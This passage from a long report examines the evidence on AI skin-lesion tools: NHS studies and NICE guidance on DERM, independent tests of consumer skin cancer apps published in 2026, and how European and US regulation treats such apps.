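McLauchlan and colleagues report that DERM correctly cleared 87.1% of the lesions that a dermatologist had diagnosed as harmless by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy had shown to be harmless.

The software and its thresholds were the same for both groups, but the lesions differed. Dermatologists biopsy a harmless lesion mainly when they cannot rule out cancer by looking, so the second group is mostly lesions that resemble cancer. DERM's developers set it to flag such lesions. SkinVision showed the same spectrum effect in Rotterdam.

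The NHS pathway could also have widened the difference. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors making the final diagnosis could see DERM's result. If a warning made a doctor more likely to order a biopsy, DERM's false alarms would have been concentrated in the biopsied group, lowering the 23.7%.

A study of DERM+, another Skin Analytics device, suggests that this effect was small. Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics and colleagues presented the study in Denver in March 2026 (HealthDay, 2026). They recruited patients who had a lesion selected for biopsy, so the software's result should not have influenced the selection. Specificity was still only 24.4%. The two devices and groups of patients may have differed in other ways, but the similar specificity suggests that the main cause was the difficulty of the lesions.

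The 87.1% figure is the relevant one for most referred patients. The widths of the poster's confidence intervals imply that about 68,000 of the 78,000 harmless lesions were in the group diagnosed by eye. Across both groups, DERM would have cleared about 79% of harmless lesions, and a hospital needs this combined figure to estimate how many appointments the software could save.

The 23.7% applies to patients whose dermatologist already thinks a biopsy is necessary. McLauchlan and colleagues conclude that DERM could prevent nearly one in four unnecessary biopsies, or about 2,300 in their data, but DERM also missed about 217 cancers. If doctors had skipped the biopsy whenever DERM labelled a lesion benign, they would have left about one cancer untreated for every ten unnecessary biopsies avoided. A "benign" label is therefore a poor reason to cancel a biopsy that a dermatologist wants.

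The DERM+ results support the same advice. The device cleared 117 of 479 harmless lesions but missed eight of 126 melanomas, a sensitivity of 93.7% (confidence interval roughly 88% to 97%). It caught all 102 squamous cell carcinomas and 99.2% of basal cell carcinomas. These figures cover only the 992 of 1,074 images that passed the device's quality check. If melanomas were equally common among the 82 rejected images, those images would include about ten, and counting them as misses would lower the melanoma sensitivity to 87%. In a clinic, though, staff could retake a rejected image or ask a doctor to look at the lesion.

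### Who checks the lesions that DERM clears

In the Birmingham and West Suffolk study, consultant dermatologists working with Skin Analytics reviewed every case that DERM had marked for discharge. They overturned 1,317 of the 3,344 decisions (39%). Twelve of the overturned cases were skin cancer, all assessed by the older of two software versions. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 476 of the 1,317 patients, so the second review also created work. Thomas and colleagues concluded that there was enough evidence to remove this review.

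Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in *Commentary*, objected that Thomas and colleagues had not explained why a quarter of the patients went unassessed. They also noticed that the recorded rate of skin cancer had fallen between the two software versions, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. A real fall of that size at both hospitals would be surprising. They argued it was more likely that many patients in the later period were still waiting for a biopsy or its result. If so, it was too early to conclude that the newer version had missed no cancers.

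Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, supplied the missing breakdown of why lesions were excluded. The most common reasons were that the lesion was too large for the lens (786 cases) or ulcerated (693). They denied that this was selection bias, since DERM is not meant for such lesions. That is reasonable for the NHS, where those patients see a dermatologist, but it means DERM's figures don't show how it would rate the excluded lesions. They accepted that unfinished diagnoses could have affected the accuracy figures and that more missed cancers might emerge.

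The later data partly support both sides. DERM did not keep its perfect record, but its sensitivity for melanoma has stayed above the 95% target.

The second readers' opinions were also the reference standard for most lesions DERM cleared, so a cancer missed by both DERM and the second reader counted as a correct result, as in SkinVision's 2019 study. The NHS figures are less vulnerable to this error because a dermatologist looked at a magnified image of every cleared lesion. Even if the second readers in the Vienna data had caught only half of the cancers DERM cleared, DERM's overall sensitivity would be about 96% instead of 98%.

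The British Association of Dermatologists has argued that a consultant still needs to confirm that a lesion is benign. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) replied that there is no such requirement. It said the company had introduced second readers to reassure hospitals and intended to phase them out. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider a second reader at first and allows them to stop once they are confident in how the system works locally. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by using DERM without a second reader.

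Removing the second reader removes the main way of finding DERM's mistakes, because a missed cancer is then found only if the patient seeks help again. Thomas and colleagues report that the company also looks for patients who return with the same lesion, sends hospitals quarterly performance reports, and has three dermatologists and an AI expert review each missed cancer. The algorithm does not update itself, so these results apply to a known version, unlike many results for consumer apps. According to NHS England's *Exploring the future*, NHS hospitals should also text patients six months after discharge to remind them to check the lesion.

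These measures depend heavily on patients returning to the same hospital. In the two-trust study, a cancer counted as missed only if the patient returned within six months, and a patient with a slow-growing melanoma could take longer. Matching discharged patients to national cancer records would find more of the missed cases.

### What NICE recommended

In its 2024 draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended more research before the NHS used DERM routinely. After formal objections, a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. The final guidance, from May 2025, allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence.

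The approval covers only adults referred by a GP, and only within a service where dermatologists assess photographs remotely. Skin Analytics must confirm each year that it is collecting the evidence, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if it does not. Hospitals should monitor DERM's accuracy, and a health professional should review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. NICE updated the evidence plan in March 2026 but left the recommendations unchanged.

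The rule about skin colour reflects how little data there is on darker skin. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from people with the two darkest skin types, and these included one basal cell carcinoma and no melanomas. DERM also cannot assess palms, soles or nails, where melanoma is most likely to develop in people with darker skin.

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. However, neither of the two comparative studies tested for equivalence, so this finding does not show that DERM misses as few cancers as dermatologists.

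| Comparison | Sensitivity of DERM | Sensitivity of dermatologists | Specificity of DERM | Specificity of dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dermatologists seeing patients in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| With dermatologists assessing photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

DERM's specificity was far lower than that of dermatologists who saw the patients in person, and about the same as that of dermatologists working from photographs. A hospital that already has a good remote dermatology service might therefore discharge few extra patients by adding DERM, although the software could save dermatologists' time. NICE considered the savings uncertain, partly because estimates of remote dermatologists' specificity range from 35% to 84%.

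The public seems to prefer the NHS model to home use. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) reports that researchers asked more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs to choose between hypothetical AI tools for skin cancer. Respondents cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and they preferred tools that professionals use in GP surgeries to tools that patients use alone.

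### Whether better models would close the gap

DERM's results show that software can catch nearly all the cancers in a group of referred patients if staff choose suitable lesions and dermatologists deal with the false alarms. They do not show whether a better algorithm could work without that support. Two 2026 papers in *JAMA Dermatology* are relevant to that question.

In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues combined 11 studies that had collected dermoscopic images from patients in clinics. On average, AI caught 80.9% of melanomas with a specificity of 75.6%, while dermatologists caught 78.6% with a specificity of 75.2%. Nine of the studies included only pigmented lesions or lesions that already looked like possible melanomas. The reviewers think this selection probably raised sensitivity and lowered specificity.

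The AI average is a poor guide to any particular product because it is a simple mean of ten results from five studies, with sensitivities ranging from 16% to 100%. Four of the ten results are for the two versions of DERM at the two NHS trusts. Without them, average AI sensitivity would fall to 69%, well below the dermatologists' figure, while specificity would rise to 79%. Sensitivity varied partly because developers set different thresholds. DERM's threshold was set with a target of at least 95% sensitivity for melanoma, whereas the algorithm that detected only 16% of melanomas had a specificity of 98%.

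The second paper, *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* by Anriot and colleagues, compared three AI systems with 652 physicians at sorting lesions into nine diagnostic categories. The 1,117 cases were chosen to include rare and difficult lesions and pictures of uneven quality. The table combines the paper's results with those in The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*.

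| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under one year's experience of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, with dermoscopic images, clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm, with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over ten years' experience | 74.2% |

PanDerm is a foundation model, a large model trained on varied data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Its image-only version was 15.5 percentage points more accurate than the older network on the same cases, so better models help. It nearly matched the most experienced physicians, and models released since the study ended in August 2025 may outperform them. PanDerm did worse when it was also given ordinary photographs and patient details.

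In classifying lesions as benign or malignant, the image-only model had a specificity of 94%, compared with 65% for the physicians. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%, though a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant would raise its sensitivity. Experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity, which matters more than specificity for a tool used to decide who can be sent home.

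Both papers tested AI on dermoscopic images, so neither can show how much a better model would help someone using a phone camera at home. Researchers could find out by running the same model on a clinician's dermoscopic image and the patient's phone photograph of each lesion. Repeating the test with an older model would show whether newer software loses less accuracy on home photographs.

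## The apps on sale in 2026 and what the law required of them

People who find a skin cancer app in an app store have only the seller's description to go on, whereas a patient whose lesion is assessed by DERM has a trained photographer, a GP and usually a dermatologist involved. On 1 December 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published a test of ten skin cancer apps that were available to the public in April of that year. The study was led by Murad Alam, a dermatologist at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. None of the apps met the researchers' targets for both sensitivity and specificity, and one missed every melanoma.

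### Ten apps and 193 patients

The researchers found the apps by searching Apple's and Google's stores for terms related to skin cancer. Some had names such as "AI dermatologist" and promised an assessment within seconds, according to International Business Times' *AI Skin Cancer Apps Fail Accuracy Test* (2026). The team uploaded photographs that clinic staff had taken of patients at Northwestern and at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The photographs showed 110 harmless lesions and 83 cancers or premalignant lesions, including 20 melanomas, and specialists had examined biopsy tissue from every lesion. The US National Cancer Institute paid for the study.

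The researchers wanted each app to flag at least 90% of the cancers and premalignant lesions and to clear at least 80% of the harmless ones. They did not name the apps, so the published results are ranges. The percentages below come from Gomenyuk (2026), *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* ("Apps with artificial intelligence recognised skin cancer poorly"), and the counts are calculated from them.

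| | Worst app | Best app | Apps that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers and premalignant lesions | 42.2% (35 of 83) | 96.4% (80 of 83) | 2 |
| Sensitivity, melanomas only | 0% (0 of 20) | 100% (20 of 20) | No separate target |
| Specificity | 0% (0 of 110) | 80% (88 of 110) | 1 |

The two apps that met the sensitivity target did so by flagging nearly every photograph. Two apps also caught all 20 melanomas, but neither had a specificity above 15%, so each raised a false alarm for at least 94 of the 110 harmless lesions. If an app had 96.4% sensitivity and 15% specificity, and 1% of its users' lesions were cancer, one in 88 of its warnings would be correct, compared with one in 100 if it flagged every lesion.

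The app with 0% specificity flagged every harmless lesion. No app had a sensitivity above 96.4%, so this one must also have missed at least three of the 83 lesions it was meant to catch. Every low-risk result it gave on these photographs was therefore wrong.

The app that met the specificity target cleared 88 lesions, the minimum required. Its true specificity on lesions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, so it could easily have fallen just short of the target.

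### The app that missed all 20 melanomas

A test on 20 melanomas can't measure sensitivity precisely, but missing all 20 is enough to rule out high sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval for 0 of 20 runs from 0% to about 17%. An app that caught 17% of melanomas would miss all 20 in about one of every 40 such tests, and an app that caught half would do so in about one in a million.

That interval is slightly too narrow, because this result was the worst of ten and so is more likely to include some bad luck. Allowing for that raises the upper limit to about 26%. An app with that sensitivity would still miss about three in four melanomas.

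By the same arithmetic, the apps that caught all 20 could have a true sensitivity for melanoma as low as 83%, which is what the Ghent team measured for SkinVision across skin cancers.

An overall sensitivity figure could have hidden an app's failure to flag any melanomas. Every app flagged at least 35 of the 83 cancers and premalignant lesions, so the app that missed all the melanomas must have flagged at least 35 of the 63 lesions that weren't melanomas. If it flagged all 63, its seller could truthfully have advertised a sensitivity of 76% for "cancerous and precancerous lesions". Alam said the greatest danger was a melanoma that an app confidently labels as fine, and buyers could not have detected that danger from the 76% figure.

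### How the choice of lesions affected the results

Trained staff took the photographs, probably in better light and focus than most people manage at home. This should have helped the apps, and the researchers said that results in everyday use could be worse. However, uploading stored pictures may have worsened the apps' results, because it bypasses any instructions or quality checks in an app's own camera screen.

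Testing on biopsied lesions had a larger effect on specificity. It lowered the apps' scores because the harmless lesions that doctors biopsy mostly resemble cancer. SkinVision and DERM also fell far short of 80% specificity on such lesions, so failing to meet both targets does not by itself prove that an app is useless.

Biopsied cancers, however, are ones a doctor noticed, which probably raised sensitivity. An app that flagged only 42% of the cancers and premalignant lesions under these conditions is unlikely to do better with users' own photographs.

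Cancers and premalignant lesions also made up 43% of the lesions tested, far more than among users, so how often warnings were correct in the study is a poor guide to how often they are correct at home. The results are least certain for people with darker skin, who were underrepresented.

Press coverage focused on the missed melanomas. In ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026), Angela Lamb, a dermatologist not involved in the study, also raised the problem of checking many spots at once. Someone who photographs ten harmless spots should expect eight or nine warnings from an app with 15% specificity, and two from the best app in the study. The number would probably be lower for ordinary moles.

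Lamb and the researchers recommend using the ABCDE checklist and seeing a doctor instead, but this study, like the earlier ones, did not compare the apps with people using the checklist.

### Four apps with names

Alam's team did not name the apps, so a customer cannot use the study to avoid the worst one. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) reports results by name. Shah and Agarwal tested four apps on 102 photographs from a public Stanford University collection. Half the photographs showed cancers, and they were divided equally between light, medium and dark skin. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnoses.

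| App and seller | Price | Cancers flagged, of 51 | Harmless lesions flagged, of 51 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, using GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Free | 30 | 10 | 59% | 80% |
| Skin Scanner Dermatology & Acne (ACINA) | $6 a week | 26 | 20 | 51% | 61% |
| Rash ID (Appsmiths) | $5 a week | 22 | 18 | 43% | 65% |
| Rash Detector (I Lov Guitars Inc.) | $9.99 a week | 17 | 9 | 33% | 82% |

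GPT-4o, a free general-purpose chatbot, did better than the three paid skin apps. It was also the only one of the four to flag cancers more often than harmless lesions by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o was released in 2024 and was already old when the study came out, so these figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. The three skin apps cost between $260 and $520 a year. Skin Scanner had an average customer rating of 4.1 stars on Apple's store, although it missed half the cancers. Star ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because a user who gets a reassuring result has no reason to suspect an error.

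The four apps together missed 62.5% of the melanomas. Average sensitivity was 43% on the lightest skin, 56% on medium and 41% on the darkest, but there were so few images that the differences could be due to chance.

The test was harder than everyday use in some ways. The cancers included rare ones such as Kaposi sarcoma and a skin lymphoma, and the apps had to name a diagnosis, which Shah and Agarwal then sorted into malignant or benign. They did not count actinic keratosis, a premalignant lesion, as malignant, so an app that flagged one would have been wrong in their study but presumably right in Alam's.

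A fifth app, AI Dermatologist, is not in the table because it returned error messages for most of the photographs, and the researchers dropped it. Earlier studies left out individual images that an app could not process, but here all of the app's results were left out. Counting the errors as failures would have given it a very low score. The errors may have come from the uploaded files and not from a problem customers would encounter, but a buyer would want to know about them either way.

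### Three earlier and wider surveys

Commercial skin cancer apps were already performing poorly before 2026. In April 2022, a team overseen by Veronica Rotemberg and Allan Halpern at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center reported in the *British Journal of Dermatology* that the apps were 59% accurate on average. Rotemberg said the team had downloaded and tested every app it could find, according to the center's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*.

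Rotemberg's comments are more informative than the average because the average does not separate missed melanomas from false alarms. The team had worried that the apps would label everything as melanoma, but found that missed melanomas were the more common problem. Alam's study found both problems, in different apps.

Practical Dermatology's *Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* attributes a much worse result to the 2022 test, saying the algorithms were 6% accurate on diagnoses absent from their training. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center attributes the 6% to a separate paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* about algorithms that teams of computer scientists had entered in a 2019 competition, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of apps on sale.

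A 2024 review in *JAMA Dermatology*, co-authored by Rotemberg, examined 41 dermatology apps with AI features. It looked for evidence behind the apps rather than testing them on photographs, and found little, although they had been downloaded many times. Apps that claimed to help with diagnosis also lacked supporting evidence, according to ReachMD's *Analysis of Dermatology Mobile Apps with AI Capability Reveals Weaknesses, Transparency Concerns* (2024).

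Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026) reports the widest count, from a European review that found 420 dermatology apps of all kinds, 60% of them aimed at patients. About 12% used AI, and a 2026 update identified 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer. Of all the dermatology apps, 24 had been through some kind of clinical trial, and researchers had studied only six in everyday use after release. Those six could include apps for acne or for talking to a dermatologist, so the number of skin cancer detectors studied this way may be even smaller.

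Only 2% of the 420 apps, about eight, reported having a CE mark. Many would not need one, because an app that reminds people to put on sunscreen is not a medical device. But even if all eight were among the 38 skin cancer tools, about 30 of those tools reported no mark. Some may have had one without mentioning it, but customers would have had no way to tell.

### What happens when apps disappear

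Sixteen apps originally qualified for Alam's study, but six of them were no longer available by April 2026. Of the apps named in the earlier tests that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, only SkinVision was still clearly on sale in 2020. Shah and Agarwal found that two apps from more recent studies, Skin Image Search and Tibot (published accuracy 80.5%), were no longer available either.

Many apps disappear before a careful study of them can be finished. If six in 16 apps disappeared every year, only about 39% would be left after two years, and the Ghent team took longer than that to publish its data. The Annals study avoided some of this delay by using stored photographs, which researchers can run through an app in days. Turnover therefore encourages independent testers to use stored photographs rather than run trials with real users, which would be more informative but might end after the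 app has been withdrawn.

It also makes sellers less likely to face consequences for a bad result. A seller can withdraw an app that has performed badly and release similar software under a new name, with no record of the earlier results. When researchers do not name the apps, as in the Pittsburgh study and Alam's, consumers cannot match the results to an app even if it is still on sale. And a company that expects to sell an app for a year or two has little reason to pay for a three-year trial.

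Nobody knows whether the six apps that disappeared were worse than the ten that stayed. If they were, the study makes the market look better than it was for people who had already bought one of the six. They could equally have been decent apps that failed to make money, since customers can't easily tell which apps are accurate and pay for those.

### Europe: from self-declaration to an outside review

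European law sorts medical devices into classes by risk, from I (lowest) to III. Under the old rules, skin cancer apps could go into class I, which also covers sticking plasters and reading glasses, as Physics World's *smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* points out. The manufacturer of a class I device prepares a technical file, declares that the product meets the legal requirements and applies the CE mark itself. No outside body checks the evidence before the product goes on sale.

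TeleSkin sold skinScan in this way. The app was available in Europe, Australia and New Zealand and gave one of two results, "typical" or "atypical". There was no peer-reviewed study to read, so customers and their doctors could not judge any tests TeleSkin may have done. Freeman and colleagues concluded that the CE process did not adequately protect the public, and Matin and Dinnes repeated the criticism a year later.

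The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, put most diagnostic software into a higher class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now at least class IIa, and is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm. Manufacturers of software in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to inspect devices. The notified body audits how the company develops its product and follows up problems, and examines its clinical evidence.

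SkinVision passed a class IIa review, and SkinScreener has a class IIa certificate. This is an improvement on self-declaration because an outside organization, called a notified body, has to accept the evidence. But the regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. The review is also largely confidential, so a customer can't learn from the certificate how many cancers the app misses.

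The right class for a consumer app is open to argument. DERM is in class III, presumably because a hospital can discharge a patient based on its result. A consumer app only advises people whether to see a doctor, so its maker can argue that the doctor makes the medical decision. That argument works when the app gives a warning, but someone who gets a low-risk result may not see a doctor. If the app has missed a melanoma, that person could come to the same harm as a patient whom DERM had wrongly cleared.

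Apps that manufacturers declared as class I before May 2021 can stay on the market under the old rules until the end of 2028 if the company applied in time for a certificate under the new rules and has not significantly changed the app. This gives companies time to gather evidence, but the second condition is a problem for AI apps, because retraining an algorithm to catch more melanomas could count as a significant change.

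### The United States: strict approval and open app stores

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that assesses a mole for cancer as a medical device. In 2020, Freeman and colleagues reported that the FDA had not approved any algorithm-based skin cancer app. In January 2026, Shah and Agarwal still described consumer skin apps as lacking FDA approval.

The FDA has been more willing to authorise tools for doctors than apps for consumers. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that analyses how light scatters in the skin, for doctors who are not dermatologists to use on lesions that already look suspicious. The doctor can examine the patient and overrule the device. A consumer app has to be safe without that check, so the evidence has to cover how users choose a lesion, photograph it and act on the result.

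On paper this system is stricter than Europe's, but Alam's team still found ten apps in the stores. An app's presence there doesn't mean the FDA has reviewed it. Some sellers describe their apps as educational or add a disclaimer, as the sellers of the apps in the Pittsburgh study did more than a decade earlier. Since the ten apps are anonymous, it is impossible to say whether any particular one was sold unlawfully.

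Strict rules with weak enforcement may leave American customers choosing mainly among the apps with the least evidence. A company that follows the law will stay out of the American market until it has FDA authorisation, while one that ignores the law, or words its claims carefully, can sell an untested app immediately.

SkinVision's 2026 trial with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, could provide some of the evidence the FDA would want. Its value for consumers will depend mostly on who takes the photographs. If clinic staff take them, the trial will largely repeat the Rotterdam and Ghent studies with American patients and newer software. If patients choose and photograph their own lesions, and the researchers follow up the ones the app rates low risk, the trial would measure how often the app misses skin cancers when consumers use it themselves, which none of the hospital tests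 of SkinVision has done.

### Stricter rules or wider access

There is a good case for stricter rules that make sellers prove their claims before they sell an app, because buyers cannot judge its quality and mistakes can be serious. Sensitivity in Alam's study ranged from 42% to 96% and specificity from 0% to 80%, but nothing in an app store shows which apps are more accurate. People can recognise a bad torch app within a minute of downloading it, but someone whose melanoma an app has missed may not discover the error for a year or more, and by then the cancer may have spread.

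People who favour access compare the apps with seeing no doctor at all. Shah and Agarwal note that about 9,500 Americans are diagnosed with skin cancer every day while access to dermatologists is shrinking, and that apps could help decide who needs an appointment. An app that catches 60% of cancers would fail any reasonable target, but it might be better than nothing for someone who would otherwise go unexamined. Rotemberg has warned people against relying on the apps but calls AI for dermatology very promising. Alam's team also said its results did not make all AI skin cancer tools useless.

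But a warning is only useful if a doctor can see the patient, so false alarms do more damage where dermatologists are scarce. Suppose 10,000 people each have one spot they want checked, 100 of the spots are cancer, and the local dermatologists have only 1,000 appointments. The table shows how many cancers the dermatologists would find if they gave the appointments at random to people the app had warned.

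| How people get an appointment | People with a warning | Cancers among them | Cancers found in 1,000 appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with no app | – | – | 10 |
| App with 96.4% sensitivity and 15% specificity | About 8,500 | 96 | 11 |
| App with 59% sensitivity and 80% specificity (GPT-4o) | About 2,000 | 59 | 29 |
| App with 83% sensitivity and 80% specificity (SkinVision) | About 2,050 | 83 | 40 |

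(SkinVision's sensitivity comes from Ghent and its specificity from the Rotterdam controls.)

The app with the highest sensitivity is almost worthless here because it sends nearly everyone to the same queue. The two with moderate sensitivity and better specificity find three or four times as many cancers as random selection would. Among the accuracy figures, this is the strongest support for the access argument. It suggests that a rule requiring 90% sensitivity could exclude some apps that would help in places with few doctors.

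The table favors the apps, though. Patients with a bleeding or fast-growing spot push harder for an appointment, and GPs refer the lesions that look worst, so real appointments do not go to people at random. An app would have to improve on this selection, and nobody has shown that these apps do. The specificities would be lower if people photographed mainly spots that had changed. The table also omits people whom the app falsely reassures. With SkinVision's figures there would be 17 of them, and some might have seen a doctor if they had not used the app.

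Consumer AI also may not improve people's decisions, since Google's tool did not significantly change how often participants chose the right next step. Price is another obstacle, because an app that costs $10 a week is a poor solution for people who can't afford a doctor. In the European review, 94% of the apps were free to download, but they were not necessarily free to use.

Skin colour further complicates the access argument. Shah and Agarwal point out that skin cancer is less common in people with darker skin but is often more advanced or deadly when they have it. They would have a lot to gain from a good app. Yet several of the main studies excluded the two darkest skin types, and Alam's included too few people with darker skin. An app could therefore reach them quickly without anyone knowing how often it was wrong for them.

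Some rules would reduce access very little. Regulators could require sellers to publish sensitivity for melanoma, sensitivity for other cancers, specificity and the share of failed photographs, along with the version tested and a description of the lesions. The seller of the app that missed all 20 melanomas would have had to disclose that result. An app with 60% sensitivity could stay on sale under such a rule, but its users would know that a low-risk result was weak evidence.

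If an app tells people they don't need a doctor, a regulator has good reason to ask that it be tested by ordinary users before sale and that missed cancers be counted afterwards. Disclosure would not be enough, because few users will work out what a specificity of 80% means for them, and many will remember only the colour of the result. A company that wants to reach people without a dermatologist needs the same evidence, because those users are the least likely to have anyone correct the app's mistakes.
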